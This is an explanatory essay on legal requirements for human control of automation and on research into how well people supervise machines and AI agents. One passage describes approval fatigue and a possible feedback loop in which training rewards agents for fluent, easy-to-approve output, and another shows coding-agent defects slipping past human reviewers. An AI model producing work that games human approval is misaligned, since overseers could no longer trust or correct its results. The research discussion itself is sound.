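# How legal assumptions of a human in control shape where AI oversight is placed

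## Why laws assume a person in control, and how they keep one there

Human oversight of automation means that people approve, monitor or set limits on a machine's work. Much of it exists because the law requires it. Rules on driving, flying, prescribing and trading were largely written when only people did these things, so they refer to a driver, a pilot or a physician. When software takes over the work, that wording remains in force, and it still determines where a person must be, what that person must do and who is held responsible when something goes wrong.

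Section 1226 of New York's traffic code, in the New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism*, forbids anyone to operate a moving motor vehicle without at least one hand, or a prosthetic device, on the steering mechanism. Lawmakers amended the section in 1971, when people steered cars by hand. The rule still calls for a hand when software can steer the car, as it can in the robotaxis of Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. Waymo ran eight cars in New York City in a pilot that ended on March 31, 2026, according to Zipper's *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* (2026). Under the city's permit, a trained specialist sat behind the wheel, according to Reuters' *New York Governor Hochul pulls robotaxi pilot expansion proposal* (2026).

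The radio station WGY reported in *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget* (2026) that companies in New York may seek an exemption to test self-driving cars but may not launch a commercial service. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing commercial robotaxis in smaller cities, then withdrew the proposal in February for lack of support. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) describes a new group through which the lobbying resumed in September.

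A person can relate to a machine in several ways, and old rules seldom distinguish between them. An ordinary taxi driver performs the task. A physician who signs a prescription drafted by software approves an output, and nothing happens until the physician signs. The specialist in a test car monitors it, and the car keeps driving unless the specialist acts, so a lapse in attention that would only delay a prescription leaves the car driving unsupervised. An engineer who decides how confident the software must be before it treats the road as clear sets limits in advance, and will be nowhere near the car when those limits matter.

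### Four things a law can do

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that a "law of the human in the loop" already exists, scattered across fields whose specialists rarely exchange ideas. The three American law professors define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made in conjunction with an algorithm. This definition covers the physician and the specialist but not the engineer. It also covers people who have no effect on the decision. Other scholars, and two of the three in earlier work, had counted only meaningful involvement. Crootof, Kaminski and Price deliberately drop that condition to study laws that put a person into a process without checking whether the person can affect it. A nominal human is someone whom the law counts as the decision-maker but who can rarely change the outcome.

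Laws affect the presence of such people in four ways. They can require a person, encourage one, discourage one or prohibit one.

Some requirements are explicit and recent. Ben Green, whose survey Crootof and colleagues cite, collected more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. A Colorado law on facial recognition requires review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act would have required two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acted on it. Similar bills are still appearing. The New York State Senate's *take the wheel act* would bar self-driving for-hire vehicles unless a human driver sits behind the steering wheel.

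Other requirements are accidents of wording. Only certain professionals may write a prescription, so when software recommends a drug, one of them must still prescribe it, whether or not the drafters intended that. Two road treaties also assume a driver. New York's one-hand rule is another example, and its history suggests how such rules last. A bill in the New York State Senate would have exempted cars with a driving automation system engaged, yet the rule was still the obstacle in 2026. Legislators and regulators can change an old rule when they want to. US federal regulators have begun clearing robotaxis that have no steering wheel, as the Associated Press reported in *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026).

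The law often discourages human involvement by not requiring it, since people are then replaced where a machine is faster or cheaper. In the first months of 2020, YouTube removed about 6.1 million videos for breaking its rules, and automated systems had flagged about 5.7 million of them. Duties to shareholders and clients add a little legal pressure to automate. Sometimes involving a person would also trigger more legal requirements. The US National Security Agency reportedly kept human review of surveillance material to a minimum because it reasoned that sorting by machine would not count as a "search" under the Constitution.

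In 2023, Crootof and colleagues knew of no law that banned having a human in the loop, though one scholar had proposed such bans. The closest examples they found were mandatory sentencing laws and the fixed tables that set compensation for workplace injuries, both of which limit a decision-maker's discretion without using a computer.

Liability law can keep a physician involved and still discourage the physician from disagreeing with the software. Today, a physician who follows a wrong diagnosis from software is more likely to face liability than the software's developer, which gives developers a reason to keep physicians in place. If the software becomes good enough that following it is the accepted standard of care, a physician who departs from it will take the legal risk, and so will have less and less reason to disagree. Crootof and colleagues thought this was some way off when they wrote.

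### How law encourages a person without requiring one

Encouragement is the least visible of the four effects, and it works through three mechanisms.

The first is regulatory arbitrage, the avoidance of costlier regulation. When a law puts heavier duties on systems that act alone than on systems that advise a person, a developer saves time and money by designing its system to advise a person. Software that supports a clinician's judgment can avoid review as a medical device in the United States, and European data protection law imposes extra duties on "solely automated" decisions. How closely the person must look at the output depends on how the law defines these categories and on whether anyone enforces the definition.

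Liability also gives companies a reason to keep a person in control. If courts look for fault in whoever was present at the moment of harm, a company benefits from having somebody there. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that hands control to a person in a split-second emergency. That is the worst time to do it, but a manufacturer that fears a lawsuit may design the car this way because the handover makes the driver more likely to bear the loss. They point to sixteen cases in which Tesla's Autopilot, a system that steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, disengaged less than a second before impact, and they suggest that Tesla may have intended to shift the blame. The timing alone can't settle that, because a system that disengages when it can no longer interpret the road would produce the same record. Whatever the motive, the drivers had no useful time to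 act.

The third mechanism shields decisions from procedural challenge, and it matters mostly for governments. American courts have struck down algorithmic decisions because the process behind them was inadequate, without having to decide whether the results were right. In a Houston case, teachers challenged the scores a private company's algorithm gave their work, and the federal court observed that without the equations and the code the scores would remain a "black box". An agency that has an official consider such a score before acting can argue that a person made the decision and can explain it. The score is still opaque, but a challenger now has to show that the official's reasoning was empty.

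A company or agency can get lighter regulation, shift liability or strengthen its procedures by involving a person, whether or not that person is good at the job. The involvement only has to be real enough to satisfy the relevant rule.

### Where the loop begins and ends

Whether a system has a human in the loop depends on how its task is defined. Crootof and colleagues, borrowing from the legal scholar Meg Jones, use the elevator as an example. If the task is to move the car to a requested floor, there has been no human in the loop since elevator operators left. If the task includes deciding when to call the elevator and which floor to go to, the passenger is still in the loop and makes most of the decisions. Both definitions are correct. A law requiring "a human in the loop of elevator operation" would therefore abolish automatic elevators under the first definition and change nothing under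 the second.

A robotaxi passenger who enters an address is like the elevator passenger. Nobody in the New York debate proposes counting that as driving, because the traffic code defines the loop by control of the steering wheel. But that boundary is a choice, and in other fields it is less obvious. In its work on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined the loop as selecting and attacking targets. Crootof and colleagues object that this definition leaves out the people who build and run systems that only recommend targets, although those recommendations can also get people killed.

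A narrow loop appeals to lawmakers because it contains one identifiable person to whom they can assign duties. It also hides other people who may have more influence. The engineers who set a car's tolerance for risk, the manager who orders every driver to use the software and the officials who lay out the streets all affect what happens, though none of them is involved in the particular decision to brake. Crootof and colleagues conclude that their own definition is useful for describing current law but misleading as a guide to regulation. They want lawmakers to regulate the whole arrangement.

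### What the person is for

Lawmakers who deliberately add a person usually reason that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". The psychologist Paul Fitts made such lists in 1951, writing about air traffic control, and said that machines excel at routine and repetition and people at improvising. The lists have some truth in them, and for a time teams of a human and a computer did beat either one alone at chess. But the strengths don't simply add up, because supervising a machine is a different job from doing the work and has its own failings. One is automation complacency, in which people pay less attention because they have come to expect the machine to work.

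Catching errors is only one reason to want a person there. Crootof and colleagues list nine overlapping roles and do not claim the list is complete.

| Role | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | A reviewer checks an algorithm's accusations of benefit fraud before the agency acts on them. |
| Resilience | A pilot takes over when the autopilot puts the aircraft into a dive. |
| Justification | An official gives a prisoner the reasons for refusing parole. |
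| Dignity | A judge passes sentence even where software predicts reoffending more accurately. |
| Accountability | A physician with the final say on a treatment answers for it. |
| Stand-in | An agency points to its reviewer as proof that it has done something about the risks of automation. |
| Friction | A regulator makes a person approve each trade in order to slow trading down. |
| "Warm body" | A driver stays in an automated truck so that the job survives. |
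| Interface | A tax adviser enters a client's details into a program and explains the result. |

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system that accused people of fraud and began to seize their wages and tax refunds with no human involvement. An audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. Among cases that a person reviewed, 44 percent of the findings were wrong. If the two sets of cases were comparable, human review helped a great deal, but a process with that error rate is still terrible.

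The roles need different powers. A corrector has to be able to change the result. Someone who explains a decision needs to understand how the machine reached it, but may not need any power to alter it. A warm body only has to be present. A job-protection rule can succeed even if the protected workers rarely intervene, so a person who is useless for catching errors may be doing exactly what a legislature wanted. But people who want one role tend to argue for another. In *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, Hughes (2026) finds that safety is a large part of the case for the proposed rule, but that the desire to protect drivers' jobs is a larger part. The rule would protect jobs as soon as the drivers were hired, but to judge it on safety, someone has to find out whether those drivers prevent crashes and whether better software would prevent more. Crootof and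 colleagues therefore want lawmakers to say which role they mean.

### The moral crumple zone

The accountability role is corrupted when a human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they believed there was too much water and switched off the emergency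 pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed "human error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

Elish objects that the story left out the designers of the control room, the managers who had tolerated clogging filters, and the regulators who had allowed poor maintenance, though she doesn't deny that the operators made things worse. She contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case the blame fell on the software and the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already traced the fault. She suggests that crumple zones form more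 easily in the first days after a spectacular accident, when there is an operator in plain view who knew that something was wrong. We can't tell from a handful of famous accidents how often this happens.

Elish writes about public blame rather than legal liability, but Crootof and colleagues apply the idea to law, where it affects who pays. If a machine causes $1 million of harm a year and a liability rule shifts 60 percent of that cost from the company to the person at the controls, a company that spends $100,000 a year to keep someone there comes out $500,000 ahead, even if that person never prevents an accident. The rule also gives the company less reason to help that person prevent accidents. Better displays or longer warnings might prevent some of the harm, but each dollar of harm prevented now saves the company only 40 cents.

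A company gains less financially from keeping a powerless operator in place when that operator is its own employee, because employers commonly have to pay for their employees' negligence. It gains most when the operator is an outsider, such as a customer driving the car or a physician in independent practice. But even an employee can take the public blame, or face a criminal charge, while the employer pays the damages.

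Responsibility can legitimately rest on the person in the loop, and Crootof and colleagues accept this when that person has "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. Their test translates into four questions for any arrangement of people and machines: what can this person see, how much time do they have, what can they change, and who answers for failure? At Three Mile Island the operators had hours and could work the pumps, but they were looking at the wrong tank, and much of the public blamed them. A specialist in a robotaxi on a New York street sees the road well enough and can brake or steer, but may have a second or less to do so. Section 1226 requires a hand on the wheel but doesn't specify who answers for a crash that the software caused.

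## How well people supervise automated systems

A law that requires a person to supervise a machine usually assumes that the person will notice when the machine goes wrong and know what to do. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the Second World War and found that supervisors fail in several separate ways, and that a remedy for one often does nothing for another. A rest break helps someone whose attention has faded, but it won't restore the skills of someone who hasn't done the job by hand for years.

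### Attention on a long watch

British airmen on wartime patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter that applies this research to tank crews.

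Mackworth published his first results in 1948. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the "Clock Test", in which a six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface, one step every second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Their accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. People who took a half-hour break after the first 30 minutes recovered completely. A telephone message urging participants to try harder, an hour into the session, sharply improved their performance. Telling another group in advance to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone made no difference.

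A watcher can miss more signals over time without becoming worse at seeing them. In the early 1960s psychologists began using signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell a signal from the background) from their criterion (how sure they need to be before they report one). Someone with a stricter criterion reports fewer real signals but also raises fewer false alarms. In many experiments the decline came from a stricter criterion, perhaps because participants had learned how rare the signals were. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of this work, adds the possibility that people stop attending to the display for a while. Researchers agree that the decline happens but disagree about its cause, which matters for design. A brighter display would help a supervisor who can't make out the fault, but would do less for one who has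 learned, correctly, that faults almost never happen.

People also detect a larger share of signals when signals come often, so each improvement in a machine is likely to make its remaining errors harder for a supervisor to catch. The safety driver in the fatal 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, was supposed to watch a self-driving test car for such rare errors. The half-hour limit isn't universal. Some demanding tasks wear people down within minutes. In other experiments, with between 6 and 36 places where a signal might appear, people watched for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed some signals throughout.

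In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) applied Mackworth's finding to industrial plants and flight decks. She concluded that nobody can watch effectively for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and that person has the same limits. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

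Her larger point was that designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. These designers also ask operators to check a machine that was installed because it does the job better than the operators do. If the machine makes decisions faster than a person can and weighs more factors, a supervisor can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

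### Complacency beside a steady machine

Automation complacency can set in when people supervise a machine while doing other work. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this complacency makes people miss failures. It differs from the decline Mackworth found, in which participants grew worse at a dull task that they did themselves.

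The 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer in four half-hour sessions. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the set-up in detail for a group of 24 adults. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and pumped fuel between tanks to hold the main tanks at a set level. Meanwhile, the computer monitored four gauges for malfunctions, with 16 in every ten-minute block. When the computer caught one, it turned on a red light and fixed the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted and press the right key.

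The experimenters varied how many malfunctions the computer caught. For half of the participants its reliability never changed, and for the other half it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

| Condition | Malfunctions the computer caught in each block | Left for the person | How well the person detected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 | Poorly throughout |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 | Poorly throughout, with no significant difference from the high condition |
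| Variable | 14 and 9 in alternate blocks | 2 or 7 | More than 80 percent after the fourth block |

The constant and variable groups performed roughly equally at first, but the variable group was doing better within about 20 minutes. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched off the gauge automation. The constant group then improved but still did worse than the variable group.

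People who worked with a computer that missed seven of 16 malfunctions were about as complacent as people whose computer missed two. The computer's consistency apparently made them complacent. The researchers had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop revising it. When a computer's performance kept changing, people had no settled view of it to rely on.

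In another experiment in the 1993 paper, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they detected failures very efficiently however reliable the machine was. So complacency depends on having other tasks that compete for attention. The 1992 experimenters may have strengthened it by telling participants to concentrate on steering and fuel, which made neglecting the gauges partly reasonable. But they also said that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch what it missed. The machine was also far less reliable than anything in an airliner's cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would be a problem even at 99 percent reliability or more, but they didn't test this.

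### Automation bias

A complacent supervisor doesn't check the machine. Automation bias occurs when people making a decision rely on the machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves. It leads to errors of omission, such as a pilot overlooking a fire because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as a pilot shutting down a healthy engine because the system wrongly reported a fire.

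Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in 2010, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, they concluded, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They traced both problems to the way people divide their attention.

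These conclusions count against any rule that relies on telling a supervisor to stay alert, but the design of the task can still help. In the flight simulation, both groups heard the same warning that the automation might fail, and only the group with automation whose reliability varied acted on it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) shows that little of this research has reached lawmakers. It surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them bills or enacted laws, and compared what they ask of people with the experimental evidence. Green concluded that most research suggests people can't reliably do any of the tasks these policies set. Policymakers seldom cited evidence that oversight works. When they did refer to research on how people use algorithms, they usually doubted that oversight would work, particularly because people rely too heavily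 on algorithmic advice. Green also worries that requiring human review makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so that agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have had to justify.

### Lost skills and slow takeovers

A supervisor may notice a failure promptly and still be unable to deal with it. Bainbridge described how this happens in process plants. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements, and the plant moves smoothly to its new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner after taking over. The operator then can't easily tell whether the plant is malfunctioning or the last correction was clumsy. This difficulty is especially serious because operators usually take over when something has gone wrong.

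Knowledge also fades when people don't use it often, and an operator learns how a plant behaves largely by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, skills the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Some operators seem to have felt this loss. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual.

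Even a person with fresh skills needs time to develop what human factors researchers call situational awareness, an understanding of what is going on. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over suddenly, as the pilots of Air France 447 did when their autopilot disconnected in 2009, has no such time and must act on very little information. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large to offset.

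Bainbridge drew a practical rule from this. If a process can run unattended for several minutes without danger, a person can work out what is wrong and shut it down. If it can fail dangerously within seconds, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers can't build a reliable automatic response, they shouldn't build the process unless the consequences of failure are acceptable. Any law that relies on a person to step in when a system can fail that quickly conflicts with this rule.

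Bainbridge argued from industrial experience and earlier studies, and didn't measure how quickly skills fade. In the other study in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants alternate between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated. They found no significant loss of performance when participants returned to fully manual work, which suggests that short spells of automation do little harm. They didn't test longer spells. The result fits Bainbridge's suggestion that operators should control the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or practice on a simulator where that is impractical. She thought that the most successful systems might need the most training, because their operators would rarely have to intervene.

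### Do people and AI do better together?

The classic experiments mostly tested whether people catch a machine's failures. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments that measure more directly what the person adds, by comparing a person alone, an AI system alone and the two together.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two combined. They measured each difference as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. On average, combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23). Where the AI alone beat the person alone,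 the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). Where the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46).

In each of two tasks from the same research team, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, and participants saw its prediction before giving their own answer.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
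| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. Participants could apparently tell which of the AI's answers about bird images were wrong, but with hotel reviews they overruled it too often when it was right.

The pattern has held for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched the literature and extracted results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons because few experimenters test the AI by itself. Results were better when the person and the AI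 handled different parts of a task. People also gained more from the AI when it explained its answers, although explanations made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The agents also included only peer-reviewed studies, so many of the systems tested are probably weaker than the ones people use in late 2026.

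The choice of comparison matters for law. A hospital that gives its doctors a new AI tool wants to know whether they do better than before, and on average people in these experiments did. A legislature that orders a company to add a human reviewer to a working system needs to know whether the system does better with the reviewer than alone. Where the system already outperforms the reviewer, the 2024 results suggest that adding the reviewer will usually reduce accuracy. As AI improves, this will happen on more tasks unless people change how they review.

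People do add accuracy in some arrangements, as in the bird experiment. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites work by Shao and colleagues in which collaboration between a person and an AI agent improved performance for both real and simulated users. However, *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites recent research suggesting that putting a person in the loop makes people more willing to use an AI system but may lower its accuracy.

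### Overseeing AI agents

An AI agent does a job in many steps, such as planning a change to a program, writing the code and testing it, and then hands over the finished work. Its user has to judge work they didn't do and may not have watched.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, heart signals and keystrokes of 36 people as they completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes introduced a defect that made an automatic check fail, and sometimes introduced a defect that passed every check. Participants readily identified the faulty work when the check failed, but they often missed defects that passed every check, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, while others had the evidence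 and misread it.

This resembles the green "OK" light in the flight simulation, because in both cases the person had to find a fault while the system reported that all was well. It also suggests that activity is a poor sign of supervision, because a user can test, prompt and approve without ever examining the part that is wrong. In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, Dissanayake and colleagues heard how this happens. One described checking carefully at first, then leaving the system to work on its own once it had seemed reliable. Another watched YouTube while the agent worked. A third started checking properly again only after an AI system cited an article that didn't exist.

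Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way developers design agents makes this worse. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiments. They say an agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow a long and fast stream of actions, and answer repeated requests for permission. After enough requests, users stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users also do less of the underlying work themselves and lose the expertise they need to judge it.

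Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using signs of human approval. If tired users approve whatever looks fluent and confident, training may reward agents for producing smooth summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken scrutiny further. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and don't show that it has occurred. Their evidence on skill loss is also indirect. It includes users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI help, a task quite different from supervising an agent.

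They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as a plan unfolds. The coding experiment partly supports both sides. People may well learn from failures they can see, but they can't learn from a silent defect until it is discovered, which may happen much later, if ever.

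Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own view before they see the agent's, that agents ask for approval only when a decision needs human judgment, and that users regularly work without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to test whether its supervisor catches them. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. An employer can reveal planted errors afterward, which should limit the damage to trust, but planting too many could still teach people to reject good work.

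### When review removes more errors than it adds

A reviewer can let an error through or overturn a correct output. Suppose a hypothetical system handles 1,000 cases and gets 20 of them wrong, and its reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors but overrides 1 percent of the 980 correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 6 errors and adds about 10, so the total rises from 20 to about 24.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer detects and corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Review reduces the number of errors only if

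*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

The left side is the share of all cases that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. In the example, these are 0.6 percent and 0.98 percent. The reviewer would have to catch at least 49 percent of the errors to break even.

The same reviewer would be useful with a less accurate system. If the system made 100 errors, the reviewer would fix 30 and introduce 9 new ones, reducing the total to 79. This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is about 3.2 percent. In practice the break-even rate is probably higher, because people detect a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system that was wrong in 93 percent of its fraud findings. A reviewer who threw out half of that system's correct findings would still reduce the number of errors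 by catching just 4 percent of the wrong ones.

An AI's error rate alone doesn't determine whether human supervision helps. The AI was wrong 27 percent of the time with both the birds and the hotel reviews, but people cut the error rate to 10 percent with the birds and raised it to 31 percent with the hotel reviews. The difference was how well they could tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

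Some errors may also do more harm than others. In the hypothetical example, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer caught were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as each one the reviewer introduced. A legislature might reasonably accept more mistakes overall to prevent a few that ruin people. The calculation also excludes the cost of employing the reviewer and assumes that a reviewer who rejects a wrong output replaces it with a right one. Chiodo and colleagues point out that some people in the loop can only stop a system, while others choose its final answer or work with it throughout. When a reviewer can only stop the system, the right output still has to come from somewhere else.

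Sending reviewers only the cases most likely to be wrong can reduce the total number of errors. Suppose the hypothetical system could flag 100 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and 15 of its 20 errors were among them. A reviewer with the same abilities as before who saw only those cases would fix between 4 and 5 errors and add about one, bringing the total down to about 16. This works only if the system can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and reviewers would still miss the errors it makes confidently, because those are not flagged.

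A regulator can't tell from the override rate alone whether a reviewer reduces errors. The first reviewer changed about 1.6 percent of the outputs and left 24 errors. A reviewer who caught 15 of the 20 original errors and wrongly overturned one correct output would also change about 1.6 percent, but would leave 6 errors.

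## The road-law rule that every vehicle must have a driver

Two treaties, signed in Geneva in 1949 and Vienna in 1968, require every vehicle on the road to have a driver. Both predate the sale of self-driving cars, and neither includes a test of how well a person supervises a machine. Diplomats have discussed how the requirement applies to automated vehicles since about 2001. They eventually agreed to treat the Vienna treaty's requirement as met if a vehicle satisfies conditions that each country sets for itself. Those conditions increasingly assign oversight to manufacturers, licensed companies and regulators, and leave less of it to people in the car.

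### What the two conventions require

The 1949 text, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Convention on Road Traffic* (1958), defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle, guides animals on a road, or is in "actual physical control" of either. Article 8 requires every vehicle to have a driver, and drivers must "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". Article 10 also requires drivers to keep their vehicle's speed under control and to drive reasonably and prudently.

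The presence of animals on the road partly explains why the rule says every vehicle must have a driver. *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2013) describes how, after the Second World War, thousands of Americans shipped their cars to Europe, where they shared the roads with people driving horses, pack animals and livestock under varied local customs. Governments wanted common rules for all these road users. The driver rule kept unattended carts off the road, and its drafters weren't choosing between a person and a computer when they wrote it.

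The Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) also requires every "moving" vehicle to have a driver, but leaves "actual physical control" out of its definition of a driver. Drivers must be physically and mentally fit, and drivers of motor vehicles must also have the necessary knowledge and skill. Countries that join must make their own rules of the road conform to the convention in substance, though they don't have to punish every violation.

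The United States has joined only the Geneva convention, while the United Kingdom belongs to both. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the American law professor Bryant Walker Smith counts 133 countries bound by at least one of the two conventions in 2020, including 47 that had joined both.

### Who can be the driver

Governments in the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, the United Nations body that administers both conventions, have read these words in at least three ways. On the strictest reading Smith describes, a driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate the vehicle, so at least some automated vehicles have no driver and break the rule. Neither definition requires a driver to be on board (people who drive cattle, for example, walk beside them), so this person might work remotely.

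Even under the strict reading, whether a driver is in control depends only on what the driver is able to do. The safety driver in the fatal Tempe crash could have braked and so would have counted as in control, whether or not anyone could expect that person to notice a rare error in time.

A broader reading also counts a human as the driver if they control the vehicle strategically, by choosing its destination or telling it to stop. This makes a robotaxi passenger a driver, much as the passenger in an automatic elevator can count as its operator. But the Vienna convention requires drivers to be fit and skilled, so a government that treated the passenger as the driver would have trouble justifying why a blind or drunk person could ride alone. It could avoid this problem by treating a dispatcher at the robotaxi company as the driver.

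Other governments hold that the driver rules don't apply to automated driving, which the drafters never considered. This reading removes the obstacle, but it also means the rules impose no duty of control on anyone when software drives.

In the 2013 essay, Smith argued that a vehicle with nobody behind the wheel would probably satisfy the Geneva convention if it performed at least as safely, reasonably and lawfully as a human driver, whether its legal driver was a human, a computer or a company. This treats control as a standard for the vehicle's behavior. The reading is generous, because the convention defines a driver as a "person" and a vehicle can behave well without anyone being able to control it. The companion law review article, Smith (2014), makes a safer argument. It starts from the principle that everything is permitted unless the law prohibits it, and concludes that the requirement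 is likely met if a human can intervene.

Remote work makes it harder to decide who counts as a driver. In a presentation, Smith (2019) described an automated vehicle that reaches a crash and stops in its lane until someone at a monitoring center sketches a path around it, which the vehicle then follows using its own sensors. Smith asked the audience whether that person was a remote driver. The strict reading suggests no, because the person never turns the wheel or touches the brake, but the broader one suggests yes, because the person decides where the vehicle goes.

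A legislature can settle such a question by designating a driver, but that person may not actually be driving. Nevada's early rules treated whoever switched on the automated system as the operator, even if that person wasn't in the vehicle. Smith (Stanford CIS, 2012) asked whether a motor vehicle department could lawfully deem someone the driver of a vehicle that, under the state's own statute, drives itself.

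In Smith's account, the strict reading appealed more to civil law countries that had joined the Vienna convention and copied its rules into their own codes. Common law countries that had joined only the Geneva convention were more comfortable with the looser readings. Governments also chose readings that suited the solutions they thought they could get. Countries that couldn't amend their treaty had more reason to find no conflict in it than countries that could.

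### How the Vienna convention changed

The first change concerned driver-assistance systems. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), governments were debating by 2013 whether a person using such a system was still "able to control" the car, and the international carmakers' association, OICA, proposed new wording. The United Nations' official record of the treaty, *Convention on Road Traffic*, dates the formal proposal to September 2014 and its acceptance to October 2015. The amendment took effect in March 2016.

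The amendment added paragraph 5bis to Article 8. Under it, a driver assistance system is deemed compatible with the driver's duty of control if it meets the international technical rules for vehicles, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. The person using the system is still the driver. Like the original rule, the paragraph is concerned with the driver's ability to intervene, so a system with an off switch can satisfy it even if the driver has stopped paying attention.

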